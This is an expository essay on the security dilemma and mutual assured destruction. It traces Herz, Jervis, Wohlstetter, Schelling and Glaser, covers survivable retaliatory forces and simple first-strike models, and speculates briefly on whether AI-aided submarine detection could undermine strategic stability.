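# Mutual Assured Destruction, the Security Dilemma and AI-Enabled Strategic Stability

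## What the security dilemma and mutual assured destruction are

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to become safer tend to make other states less safe. Scholars developed the idea around 1950 to explain why states that only want to be safe still arm against each other and sometimes fight. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which two nuclear rivals could each absorb an attack and still destroy the attacker. The idea grew out of American nuclear planning in the 1950s and 1960s. MAD looks like an exception to the security dilemma, because each side's ability to retaliate threatens the other, yet both may be safer when both have it. This exception depends on retaliatory forces that can survive an attack, so strategists now ask whether artificial intelligence could help one side find and destroy the other's.

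### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He started from anarchy, which in this literature means only that no authority stands above the competing groups to protect them. Groups in that position fear attack, so they acquire power. Their neighbors then feel less secure and arm in turn, which gives the first group more reason to fear. Herz called this a "vicious circle," and it can happen even when no group is an aggressor.

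The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached much the same idea at the same time. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, a lecture he published in 1950, he observed that people at war see only the enemy's sins, while historians long afterwards often find that each side was half right and that a "terrible predicament" set them against each other. He took the idea further in a 1951 book. *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (Booth and Wheeler, 2008) describes his view that leaders know their own intentions are peaceful and cannot grasp how anyone else could doubt it. Butterfield saw no way out of this, but Herz thought that two adversaries could come to see each other's hostile behavior in a different light.

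The security dilemma arises partly because defensive weapons can also support an attack. A shield is defensive by itself, but a soldier who also has a sword can use the shield to help him attack. Booth and Wheeler point out that Russian and Chinese planners have seen American missile defenses this way. Offense-defense differentiation is whether observers can tell forces that protect a state from forces that let it attack. The offense-defense balance is whether it is easier and cheaper to attack or to protect what one has. The dilemma is worst where attack is easy and the two kinds of force look alike.

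The standard example from before the nuclear age is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany, which the political scientist Robert Jervis discusses in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid coasts, stop other countries' trade and cut off their colonies. When Germany began building a powerful fleet, British leaders objected that it could only be a weapon against them. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin." Jervis thought Grey was half correct. The German navy was directed against Britain, so this is not a pure case of two frightened and peaceful states. But the British often forgot that their own fleet held German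 colonies and trade hostage in any quarrel.

Jervis wrote that "many of the means" by which states seek security make other states less safe, not that all of them do, and the abstract of *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* includes the qualifier "tend." Rosato (2026) comes closer to the stronger claim in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, arguing that great powers are always under the security dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. His argument still allows for particular forces that make both sides safer, since a danger can be permanent without every step adding to it.

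The strong claim is tested here, and it is much easier to refute than Jervis's. One well-established case in which a state became safer and its rival did not become less safe would refute it. That case would not contradict Jervis's wording, and Jervis himself counted mutual deterrence among the conditions that ease the dilemma.

### First strikes and the forces that survive them

A first strike is an opening nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before that side can use them. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation. Strategists use "counterforce" for attacks on nuclear forces and the weapons for such attacks, and "countervalue" for attacks on cities.

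The argument over which targets matter began almost as soon as the bomb existed. In his chapter of Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), Michael Gerson traces it to two books published in 1946. Bernard Brodie held that atomic bombs chiefly threatened cities and that no victory would be worth the retaliation. William Borden expected a "war-between-the-bases," in which each side would attack the other's bombers first and could leave the cities for later. If Borden was right, a first strike might destroy the bombers needed for the retaliation Brodie described. American officials came to share that worry even while the United States was far ahead, with 428 atomic weapons to the Soviet Union's 25 in 1951. NSC-68, a leading policy paper of the period, warned that two large arsenals might incite war, because the side that struck by surprise would gain so much.

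By the late 1950s, the common view in the West was more relaxed. It held that two nuclear powers were like two scorpions in a bottle, and that neither would dare to attack. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958), written at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, disputed this view: "Deterrence, however, is not automatic." It depends on the force that would survive the enemy's best attack, and a planner can learn little about that force by counting weapons in peacetime.

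Wohlstetter gave his clearest illustration in reply to the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that even with 10,000 missiles against ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers, only a madman in Moscow would attack. Wohlstetter assumed that each bomber was at a separate base, in a shelter that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater. He put the chance of one of them surviving the attack at about one in a million. That figure would follow if a thousand missiles targeted each bomber, each with an independent 1.4 percent chance of destroying it.

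Survival was also only one of six hurdles that Wohlstetter set for a retaliatory force:

1. It must operate safely and affordably for years of peace.
2. It must survive the enemy's attack.
3. Leaders must be able to decide to retaliate and get the order through.
4. The weapons must reach enemy territory.
5. They must get past fighters and missile defenses.
6. They must destroy their targets in spite of shelters and evacuation.

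A force that fails at any one of these does not deter. The third depends on nuclear command, control and communications, meaning the people, sensors and networks a state uses to detect an attack and order a launch.

States have tried to clear the second hurdle with three kinds of launcher, each hard to destroy for a different reason.

**Silo missiles** sit in hardened underground tubes. An attacker can learn where they are, but a warhead has to land very close to destroy one, and if the silos are far enough apart, each takes at least one warhead to destroy. The threat to them is therefore a large number of accurate warheads. Speed of launch also matters. Schelling recalled in his foreword to Colby and Gerson that the United States gave up early missiles whose fueling could take longer than the flight of a Soviet missile, and put the quick-firing, solid-fuel Minuteman in dispersed silos instead.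 A state that doubts its silos would survive an attack can adopt launch on warning, a policy of retaliating when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. It then has to trust its sensors, because nobody can reliably call a missile back.

**Submarines** survive by hiding. An attacker would have to find nearly all of those at sea at about the same time. Wohlstetter thought submarines had a particular advantage at the second hurdle, surviving an attack. But he saw severe problems at the third, making and communicating the decision to retaliate, because an enemy could jam long-distance signals or destroy the centers that send them.

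**Bombers and mobile launchers** survive by moving. A bomber on a runway is an easy target, so it needs enough warning to take off, though unlike a missile it can turn back. In 1956 American bombers averaged 31 hours in the air per month, about four percent of the time, and Wohlstetter thought it extremely expensive to keep a third of them aloft. Missiles on trucks can leave their garrisons in a crisis and scatter. According to Acton's *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013), every nuclear-armed state has road-mobile missiles, missile submarines or both, even though mobile weapons generally carry less and hit less accurately. Acton also notes that scattering mobile missiles can look like preparation for war and raises the chance of an accidental or unauthorized launch.

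Concealment protects submarines and mobile missiles, so better sensors endanger them far more than they endanger silos, whose positions are already known. Buying more bases is a poor substitute for concealment or hardening because an attacker can destroy the added forces for much less than they cost. The cost-exchange ratio measures this as the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends on forces. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and equipment, cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while an intercontinental missile cost about $16 million. After allowing for missiles that fail or miss, he put the attacker's advantage at ten to one or better, which means spending about ten cents or less to cancel each dollar.

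Wohlstetter also did not accept that the prospect of terrible losses would always deter an attacker. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered. Its leaders might face a crisis in which waiting looked more dangerous than striking, for instance if they expected an American attack. In his account, deterrence depends on how a potential attacker compares those risks, and the vulnerability of the other side's forces affects the comparison.

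### From surprise attack to assured destruction

The economist Thomas Schelling took up that last possibility the same year in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which analyzes how each side's fear of attack can feed the other's until a small initial danger becomes a large one. The practical lesson was that a state has reason to want its enemy's retaliatory forces to be safe, which was an unusual idea in military thinking. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, accepted it. According to Schelling's foreword, McNamara told the Senate that the United States was building invulnerable forces and that he was pleased the Soviets were doing the same. When some senators asked why he would not prefer a vulnerable enemy, he answered that Soviet leaders could not think of attacking the United States unless they believed their own forces were open to a preventive or preemptive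 attack.

McNamara also turned second-strike capability into a planning standard called "assured destruction." The armed services wanted more weapons than he thought useful, and he used the standard to define how many were enough. It required American forces to be able to absorb a full Soviet first strike and still kill a specified share of the Soviet population and destroy a specified share of Soviet industry. In 1965 he set the shares at a quarter to a third of the population and about two-thirds of industry. By 1968 they were down to a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of industry. The standard was meant for sizing forces and holding down budgets, and actual war plans still included many military targets.

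Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute who favored missile defenses, added "mutual" to McNamara's phrase "assured destruction" around 1970 so that the initials spelled MAD. He meant to ridicule the idea that a government should leave its own people exposed, but the name remained in use.

Brennan's joke blurs the difference between MAD as a condition and MAD as a policy. The condition exists whenever both sides have second-strike capability, whether or not either government likes it. The policy is a choice to accept mutual vulnerability, in which neither side can protect its population from the other's retaliation, and to stop trying to escape it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which tightly limited missile defenses, came closest to such a policy. But according to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, the United States spent enormous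 sums after 1972 on accurate counterforce systems such as the MX missile and the Trident D-5 submarine missile. President Nixon, who signed the treaty, wanted nuclear superiority and did not believe the argument for stability. Evidence that Washington rejected MAD as a policy therefore does not show that the condition was absent, although it does suggest that some leaders thought they could escape it.

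One reason for the reluctance was extended deterrence, the threat to use one's own nuclear weapons in defense of an ally. The United States could fairly easily deter a Soviet attack on its homeland, but it was harder to convince anyone that an American president would start a nuclear war over West Germany if Soviet retaliation was certain. Counterforce weapons, which might limit that retaliation, made the threat more believable but also made Soviet forces less secure.

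### What "stability" means

Schelling explained that the word "stability" was borrowed from physics, where a stable equilibrium recovers after a disturbance and an unstable one does not. Wohlstetter's "delicate" balance was an unstable one. Historians disagree about how naturally the idea of stability followed from nuclear deterrence. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019) argues that Schelling took it from the economic models he had trained on, and that other strategists adopted it quickly because it justified deployments they already preferred.

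Strategic stability now has two standard parts, crisis stability and arms-race stability. Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to strike first during a confrontation. Arms-race stability is the absence of pressure to answer every increase in the other side's forces. Acton treats them as one phenomenon on different timescales, because a government that fears its forces are vulnerable might fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours or days, or build more of them over several years. He also warns against judging crisis stability by weapons alone. Survivable forces on both sides are necessary for it, but panic, bad advice or a misread signal can still push leaders toward striking first.

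Two states could be stable by the definitions above and still fight often. The stability-instability paradox is the idea that stability at the nuclear level makes smaller wars between nuclear rivals more likely, because neither side expects a limited fight to end in a nuclear exchange.

Officials and scholars also use "strategic stability" more broadly. Acton reports that Edward Warner, an American arms-control negotiator, distinguished three senses: the narrow one; the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear-armed states; and, most broadly, peaceful and harmonious relations in a region or the world. American documents mostly use the narrow sense. Russian officials have stretched the term to cover imbalances in conventional forces. Much of the Chinese literature ties it to balance and symmetry, so some Chinese writers have doubted that it can describe relations between China and a much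 stronger United States.

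## The theoretical case that secure retaliatory forces make both sides safer

The standard case that MAD eases the security dilemma comes from the same 1978 article in which Jervis discussed the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany. He identified the two variables that matter most in determining when one state's gain in safety comes at another's expense, and argued that nuclear forces able to survive an attack push both variables in a favorable direction.

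### When one state's safety costs another's

Jervis began with Rousseau's story about hunters who can trap a stag only if they all cooperate. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter would most like to share the stag, then to catch a rabbit while the others wait, then for everyone to chase rabbits, and would least like to wait while someone else runs off. Among states, the stag is mutual disarmament, and the worst outcome is to be disarmed while others are armed. A government that would prefer mutual disarmament may still arm because it cannot be sure that the others will hold back. Game theorists call this the Stag Hunt. In the better-known Prisoner's Dilemma, each player would most like to exploit a partner who cooperates, so two rational players who meet only once will both refuse to cooperate.

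Jervis thought fear of the worst outcome drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that no surprise attack can destroy has time to see what a rival does and need not match every increase in its arms. But if the state is safe only because it is much stronger than its neighbors, they have reason to worry. In his account, the best arrangement is one where a state loses little if a rival cheats but a great deal if cooperation breaks down. He thought this nearly holds when defending is easier than attacking, or when two sides deter each other because neither can protect itself.

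The offense-defense balance, the first of his variables, covers two questions. One, which mostly affects arms races, is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defensive forces to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces for attack. Suppose it takes fifty cents to offset a dollar. If one side adds $100 million of forces, the other restores its position with $50 million, the first answers with $25 million, and the responses shrink until the whole exchange has cost about $200 million. If it takes $1.50, the responses grow from $150 million to $225 million to $338 million and keep rising.

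The other question is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to attack or to wait. The answer matters mostly in crises. European governments in 1914 believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other side's mobilization, so each had a reason to attack even if it only wanted to keep what it had. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thought that if the governments had known this, their armies would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

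Offense-defense differentiation is the more powerful of the two variables. A defensive advantage only reduces the harm that one state's gain does to another, while forces that protect a state without helping it attack eliminate that harm. Jervis knew that such forces are rare. He cited the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga, who said that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Jervis answered that weapons can often still be compared, since a line of forts cannot occupy a neighbor's land and mobile heavy artillery is most valuable to an army that has to break through forts.

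### Why retaliation works like a strong defense

Jervis argued that nuclear weapons affect the security dilemma as if defense were dominant. Nobody can stop a large nuclear attack, which seems to give the offense an extreme advantage. Jervis called this "a triumph not of the offense, but of deterrence," because attacking makes no sense when the victim would destroy the attacker in turn.

The first is that security is relatively cheap. When Jervis wrote, the United States spent less than one percent of its national product on deterring a direct attack, and most of that went to duplicate systems bought as insurance. This is compatible with Wohlstetter's warning twenty years earlier that deterrence would be hard to achieve. Jervis was describing what a very rich country paid to maintain its deterrent after two decades of work on the vulnerabilities that worried Wohlstetter. His figure does not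 show that security is cheap for a poorer state, or for one whose forces have just become easier to find.

Both sides can also have second-strike capability at once, whereas only one can hold a given province or be the stronger. For example, each can have submarines that the other cannot find.

Third, second-strike capability survives wide changes in the other side's forces. The political scientist Charles Glaser explains why in Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable*, a set of essays on Jervis's 1989 book *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution*. Thermonuclear weapons are enormously destructive and, for a wealthy superpower, relatively inexpensive. The retaliator also needs to destroy only between tens and a few hundred targets to bring down a society. If the number is 200 and each surviving warhead destroys one target, an attacker facing 10,000 warheads, roughly what each superpower deployed during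 the Cold War, would have to destroy more than 98 percent of them to prevent that outcome. If the defender doubled its force, the attacker would have to destroy more than 99 percent. Against 300 warheads, the attacker would have to destroy only a little over a third. The argument is therefore much stronger for large arsenals than for small ones, unless the small ones are very well hidden.

Finally, neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Glaser defines MAD partly by the condition that a state could do essentially as much damage by retaliating as by attacking first. Each side therefore loses little by waiting, and the reciprocal fear of surprise attack that Schelling described has no basis.

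### Why protecting cities counts as offense

Jervis argued that once neither side can protect its civilians, the ability to destroy cities is defensive, although most statesmen between the world wars had reasonably regarded weapons that threatened civilians as offensive. A state can credibly threaten terrible retaliation for an attack on itself or its closest allies, but it cannot credibly use the same threat to make a rival give up something the rival already holds. A state could change the status quo if it could protect its own population with interceptors or shelters, or by destroying the other side's missiles on the ground.

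Interceptors can alarm a rival even when they could stop only a small share of its warheads. Suppose that two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and that one of them builds interceptors able to stop 100. If the other country attacks first with everything it has, 900 warheads still land. But if the country with interceptors attacks first and destroys 900 warheads on the ground, its rival can send back only 100, and the interceptors stop them all. The interceptors therefore protect their owner much better if it strikes first. The owner may never intend to do so, but the rival's leaders cannot be sure of that, so they have a reason to build more missiles in peacetime and to fire early in a crisis.

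This is why some arms controllers of the 1970s opposed interceptors around cities but favored them around missile fields, where they protect the retaliatory force and leave the population exposed. By the same reasoning, Jervis counted hardened silos and warning systems as purely defensive, because they do not make a first strike easier. He counted city defenses and very accurate warheads as mainly offensive.

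Land-based missiles can destroy cities in retaliation, but they can also destroy the other side's land-based missiles. When each side buys more of them for safety, it makes the other less safe. How much less safe depends on how many warheads it takes to destroy a silo. Jervis thought submarine missiles were different because they were probably not accurate enough to destroy many military targets and were not the main weapon against other submarine missiles. The hard part of attacking submarines is finding them, which takes sensors, aircraft and other submarines. So when both sides rely on submarine missiles, each can build as many as it likes without the other needing to respond.

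Accurate missiles such as the Trident D-5 have since invalidated the first of these reasons. The second still holds, because an accurate missile does not help find a submarine. But it holds fully only when both sides keep their retaliatory forces at sea. If one side depends on silos, the other side's accurate submarine missiles threaten those silos much as land-based missiles would.

Jervis also saw two problems with distinguishing antisubmarine forces from submarine-launched missiles. First, a state that wants to keep its own submarines safe has to do some research on antisubmarine warfare, if only to learn what the other side might be able to do. Second, navies hunt submarines for other reasons. American officials expected that in a long European war they would have to protect Atlantic shipping from Soviet attack submarines. Jervis thought it would be difficult but not impossible to design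 a force that could do this without endangering Soviet missile submarines. He suggested that the United States might give up some of its ability to protect shipping to reassure Moscow.

### Jervis's four worlds

The two variables can each take two values, which gives four possible worlds. Jervis described a nuclear version of each.

| World | Which side has the advantage | Can observers tell offensive forces from defensive ones? | Jervis's general judgment | Nuclear version |
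|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offense | No | Doubly dangerous | Both sides rely on vulnerable weapons aimed at each other's forces, and both understand this |
| 2 | Defense | No | A security dilemma, but the two sides' security needs may be compatible | Both rely on fairly invulnerable land-based missiles with single warheads and believe that limited nuclear war is impossible |
| 3 | Offense | Yes | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Both rely on submarine missiles, but submarine hunting is very effective |
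| 4 | Defense | Yes | Doubly stable | Both rely on submarine missiles, submarine hunting is not good enough, and nobody takes limited nuclear war seriously |

Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 resembled World 1, because its leaders believed the offense had the advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive forces. The 1950s shared some of these features, and he remarked that the decade would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how vulnerable their bombers and missiles were. He thought World 1 could return if both superpowers came to rely on land-based missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. An attacker with single-warhead missiles needs more than one to destroy a missile in its silo, so it uses up its own force faster than it destroys the other side's. Putting several warheads on each missile can let the attacker destroy more missiles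 than it uses.

World 2 is closest to most of history, since attacking has usually been harder than defending and few armies have been useful only for attack or only for defense. MAD does most to ease the security dilemma in World 4.

Jervis considered World 3, in which submarine hunting works, unlikely and gave it a single paragraph. Submarine missiles would still not threaten other submarines, so a state could show that it was peaceful by not building the forces that do. But Jervis doubted that states would hold back, because most governments would like more protection than the other side's fear of retaliation. And a government that knows it would never exploit its own safety is likely to assume that others know this too, so it will not expect its submarine hunting to frighten anyone. Jervis found it "easy to see" how tension could then spiral. His table lists this world as having no security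 dilemma, but that is true only if states hold back.

AI might create World 3 if it could pick out submarines from sensor data that analysts can now learn little from. Whether it can is a technical question outside Jervis's theory, but the theory suggests that the outcome might be worse than he described. He assumed that other states could see when a state was staying out of submarine hunting. If the same sensors and software tracked attack submarines, missile submarines and ordinary shipping, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was. The offense would then have the advantage and offensive preparations would be hard to distinguish from defensive ones, which is World 1.

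### What the case refutes

Secure retaliatory forces can make both sides safer, contrary to the strong claim that whatever one state does to become safer makes its rivals less safe. If two rivals have equal arsenals on unprotected bombers and one moves its weapons to submarines, that state becomes safer because its rival can no longer disarm it. The rival is hardly more exposed, since those warheads could already reach its cities. It also has less reason to fear an attack, because the state with submarines no longer has to fire early to avoid losing its weapons.

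The rival does lose the ability to reduce the damage to itself by striking first if war comes anyway. The counterexample therefore depends on judging that the lower chance of war is worth more than that ability. This judgment is easy to accept when arsenals are so large that even a very successful first strike would leave enough warheads to destroy the attacker, but harder to accept when one side has only a few weapons. According to Glaser's essay in Gavin's roundtable, the theory's advice against large counterforce and missile defense systems may not apply when one state lacks an assured ability to destroy the other, as with the United States and North Korea.

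The starting point of the comparison matters too. Two secure arsenals are safer for everybody than two vulnerable ones, but Americans became less safe when the Soviet Union first became able to destroy American cities. Making an existing arsenal survivable refutes the strong claim, though acquiring an arsenal may well fit it.

This is a limiting case in Jervis's theory, since World 4 arises when both variables take their most favorable values. Rosato rejects offense-defense theory, the framework behind the four worlds, and argues that structural realism explains the security dilemma better. One type of weapon that harms nobody's security does not settle that larger dispute about why great powers compete.

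*The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) is the best-known refinement of the argument. Jervis had explained in a 1976 book that states seeking security get "too much and too little": too much because they become able to threaten others, and too little because the others respond. Glaser pointed out that this explains why a state loses what it gained from its buildup, but not why it should end up less safe than before. Jervis had also suggested that states assume the worst when they cannot read a rival's motives. Glaser thought this was a mistake in logic, because a state without new information has no reason to change its opinion. A buildup can produce a spiral between rational states if it gives the rival new information. Glaser calls states "greedy" if they would expand even when already secure. A buildup damages relations when a greedy state would have been more likely to undertake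 it than a frightened one.

An example with invented numbers shows how this applies to retaliatory forces. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is greedy. It believes that a greedy state has a 90 percent chance of building accurate land-based missiles, and a merely frightened state has a 30 percent chance. If the rival builds them, the government should raise its estimate to 75 percent. If the rival instead builds submarines, a secure retaliatory force that greedy and frightened states are equally likely to build, the estimate should stay at 50 percent.

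Secure forces do not reduce suspicion, however. Jervis had expected peaceful states in World 4 to recognize one another by the forces they chose. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that when the defense has the advantage, every kind of state buys defensive forces, so buying them does not reveal a state's motives. A state then has to make large concessions to show that its motives are benign. Montgomery concludes that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when observers can tell offense from defense and neither has the advantage. If this is right, two states with secure forces can be safe from each other and remain suspicious for decades. That weakens Jervis's claim that peaceful states can recognize one another, but not his claim that secure forces make both sides safer.

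Governments have to choose between two nearly contradictory policies, which Jervis (1989), in *Le débat sur les notions de dissuasion et de sécurité*, calls the lessons of Munich and Sarajevo. The first is to build arms and alliances against an aggressive rival, and the second is to use moderation and arms control with a frightened one. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, applies the same distinction to China and Russia: the standard prescription is to deter a greedy state, but policymakers dealing with an insecure one have to consider the security dilemma. Secure retaliatory forces are attractive partly because they suit both cases, deterring a greedy rival from attacking while giving a frightened one little new to fear.

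The political scientist Randall Schweller took a stronger position in a 1996 article. As Glaser describes it, Schweller held that there is no security dilemma when a greedy state exists, because the conflict then comes from that state's ambitions. This suggests that security is rarely zero-sum, since states that wanted only security could usually all have it. If so, the strong claim fails even without nuclear weapons.

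But Schweller says little about what governments know. Two states may both be content yet unable to confirm it. Jervis adds that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a state that is content today may not be in ten years. Glaser notes that a state that wants only security but faces a greedy rival may see value in expanding to protect itself. Its preferences then look like those in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Secure retaliatory forces are useful in these situations because they protect a state that has misjudged its rival.

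### Resolve, numbers and limited nuclear war

Jervis raised several objections to his own argument. Deterrence depends on each side believing that the other would run a high risk of total destruction before giving up its vital interests, so resolve matters more than it did when armies could protect a country. If one side can look resolute only by making the other look weak, the security dilemma returns in a new form. States might buy weapons just to look determined. Jervis replied that weapons are only one of many signs of resolve, and that governments judge resolve dispute by dispute. Each state is most likely to stand firm on what it cares about most, so both can show that they would fight for their own security.

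This reply is convincing for attacks on a state's homeland, but less so for places that both sides care about, where one side's firmness does harm the other's interests. West Berlin, for example, had little material value, but President de Gaulle of France feared that any Western weakness there would change how the Soviets and the western Europeans saw the American guarantee. Gavin suggests that nuclear weapons may have caused the Berlin crisis, kept it from becoming a war and prevented a settlement.

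A related objection is that numbers matter if people believe they do. If leaders with many more missiles than they need think this gives them an advantage, they will stand firmer in a crisis, and the weaker side may back down. Jervis answered that such beliefs depend heavily on what governments say. If American officials consistently described extra missiles as a waste of money, allies and neutrals would be unlikely to measure American power by counting them, and the side with more could not safely rely on the other to yield. This answer is logically sound, but politicians would find it hard to keep saying this while the other side builds more missiles. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, also writing in Gavin's roundtable, thinks leaders pursue superiority and missile defense because they find vulnerability politically and psychologically unacceptable.

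The most serious of these objections is that nuclear war could be limited. A second-strike capability is clearly enough for security if nuclear war must be all or nothing. But a rival with more weapons might destroy a state's forces a few at a time. At each step the victim could attack cities and invite its own destruction, or reply in kind and use up its smaller arsenal. The rival could also explode a warhead high over a city to show that it was serious. To be safe against such attacks, a state would need enough accurate weapons to fight a controlled war, and it could use the same weapons to threaten others.

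American policy moved in this direction. *Deterrence* (Amadae, 2015) reports that President Nixon signed a directive in January 1974, while James Schlesinger was secretary of defense, that called for plans for limited nuclear strikes. War plans already included many military targets. The new policy was to target what the Soviet Union would need to recover after a war, and to spare some targets that Soviet leaders valued so that the United States could threaten them later. President Carter extended the policy in 1980 with a directive that prepared the country for a prolonged nuclear war.

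Amadae traces this change partly to game theory. Schelling modeled the nuclear standoff as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side would rather dominate than live in peace, even if it were certain of the other's good behavior. He hoped to show that secure retaliatory forces would still keep the peace. Amadae argues that this defense of MAD could not work on its own terms, because a strictly rational player would not carry out the threat to retaliate. Once deterrence had failed, killing millions of people would no longer achieve anything. Strategists who accepted the model therefore looked for threats that would make sense to carry out, which were threats to fight and win. Amadae thinks they used the wrong model, because by the late 1960s both sides had forces that could withstand a first strike.

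Jervis replied that limited strikes need the other side's cooperation. A state that starts a limited nuclear war has to be confident that its opponent will accept the limits, which is hard if the opponent has always said that any nuclear war would get out of control. For example, in a memo on Berlin that President Kennedy read in July 1961, Schelling argued that nuclear strikes should convey risk and resolve more than destroy military targets. Gavin objects that the Soviet Union might have mistaken such a strike for the start of a general war and retaliated with its full arsenal.

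Jervis conceded that if states take limited nuclear war seriously, half the advantage of putting both sides' forces at sea disappears, because the weapons a state needs for protection are then also useful for aggression. In his table, that moves the superpowers from World 4 to World 2, where the security dilemma operates but the defense still has the advantage. MAD still holds, because a state with a dozen limited options remains just as vulnerable to retaliation.

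### Allies and smaller wars

Extended deterrence is harder to reconcile with the argument than deterring attacks on the homeland because, as Jervis acknowledged, the means of protecting Western Europe also posed some danger to the Soviet Union. Herman Kahn, a strategist who had worked at RAND, argued that the United States could still deter a major attack on its allies without being able to disarm the Soviet Union. In his view, the expected Soviet retaliation would be bad enough to stop an unprovoked American attack, but perhaps not bad enough to stop an American response if the alternative was losing Europe.

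Jervis accepted the logic but doubted that states could put it into practice. The losses the United States would suffer from Soviet retaliation would have to fall within a particular range, and governments on both sides tend to calculate conservatively. Moscow would worry that the losses were too low to restrain Washington, while the allies would worry that they were too high for Washington to keep its promise to defend them. Secure retaliatory forces therefore make the two superpowers safer from each other much more reliably than they make their allies safe.

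The political scientist Glenn Snyder set out the stability-instability paradox in 1965. He held that nuclear weapons had added a second balance of power on top of the older one, which still existed. If both sides are confident that neither will use nuclear weapons, preventing war depends more on the conventional balance. Jervis agreed that violence below the nuclear threshold would remain a problem even in World 4.

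Glaser's essay in Gavin's roundtable separates a sound version of the paradox from a misleading one. In the sound version, if two nuclear rivalries are otherwise equal, the one with the lower risk of escalation will have a higher risk of conventional war. This does not imply that conventional war is more likely than it would be without nuclear weapons. The misleading version assumes that the risk of escalation is zero. But even when neither side has any reason to strike first, a leader could order a limited nuclear attack, or some weapons could go off by accident.

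A rough calculation shows why even a small risk of nuclear war can deter a conventional attack. Suppose a government would gain something worth 1 from a successful attack and lose something worth 10,000 in a nuclear war. If it simply compares expected gains and losses, the attack is not worthwhile when the chance of escalation is above one in 10,000. Improving stability so that the risk falls from one in a hundred to one in a thousand makes the attack less frightening, as the paradox holds, but still not worthwhile. However, leaders may not reason this way about very small probabilities, and may treat one in a thousand as zero.

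During the Cold War, analysts used the extreme version to argue for regaining nuclear superiority and for large conventional buildups in Europe. Jervis wrote in his 1989 book that neither was needed as long as escalation remained possible. Glaser thinks this goes slightly too far and that conventional strength may be worth more under MAD than Jervis allowed, which seems right for a state defending a distant ally.

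### How long the condition lasts

All of these arguments assume that second-strike capability will last, or at least that governments expect it to. Jervis wrote in 1989 that a shield able to protect society was impossible "in this century if not forever," and Glaser observes that the difference between "this century" and "forever" is significant. Two rivals have little to compete over if the shield will never work, but if it will be impossible only for a decade or two, each has a reason to start working on it now and to worry that the other already has. Even a small chance that competition could end MAD would make competition more intense.

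Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two critics of the theory, argue that better technology is making it easier for advanced states to attack nuclear forces. They also conclude that countries with considerable resources can still keep their forces survivable, though this takes money and effort. They expect any state that can break the nuclear stalemate to try. Glaser replies that a rational state can instead spend money on protecting its own retaliatory forces and leave its rival's alone. This makes the most sense when destroying a rival's forces is no easier than protecting one's own. The choice also depends on how much bargaining power a government thinks it would gain from being somewhat less vulnerable than its rival.

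Glaser expects most of Jervis's predictions to hold despite this kind of uncertainty. As long as an all-out war would destroy both countries today, each has the same reasons to avoid war and be careful in a crisis, whatever it expects in twenty years. Arms racing may be the exception, because forces take years to build and governments have to plan for what the other side might be able to do by then. On this view, advances in finding submarines could start an arms race well before they gave either side a reason to strike first.

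## Mathematical models of first strikes and retaliation

Mathematical models estimate how secure retaliatory forces have to be and what happens when they become somewhat less secure. These estimates depend heavily on each model's assumptions, and several of the models contradict one another.

### When fear of attack feeds on itself

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fear that the other is about to, or that the other fears the same of him. Schelling asked whether a small danger could grow with each round of this reasoning if both players calculated correctly.

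In his model, peace is worth 1 to each side, and a war in which both attack at once is worth 0. A successful surprise attack is worth *h*, which is less than 1, and being surprised costs *h*. Each side also has some probability *P* of attacking when it should not, because a leader is irrational, somebody blunders, or its rival has misread what it wants. Both sides know these probabilities. A state that waits can expect (1 − *P*) − *Ph*, where *P* is its rival's probability. A state that attacks can expect (1 − *P*)*h*. Waiting is therefore better as long as

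*P* < 1 − *h*

If *h* is 0.5, a state should wait unless it thinks an unprovoked attack is at least 50 percent likely. At 20 percent, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4. At 80 percent, waiting is worth −0.2 and attacking 0.1.

Surprisingly, the fears do not compound. If both probabilities are under the limit, neither side chooses to attack, and the only remaining danger is the one assumed at the start of the model. If one side's probability is over the limit, the other side attacks in self-defense, the first side foresees this, and both attack at once.

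Secure retaliatory forces matter because they reduce *h*. If a surprise attack is worth only 0.1, the limit rises to 90 percent. Schelling concluded that a state can gain by visibly weakening its own ability to surprise its enemy, or even by paying to improve the enemy's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault, where one should buy the other a padlock if he cannot afford his own.

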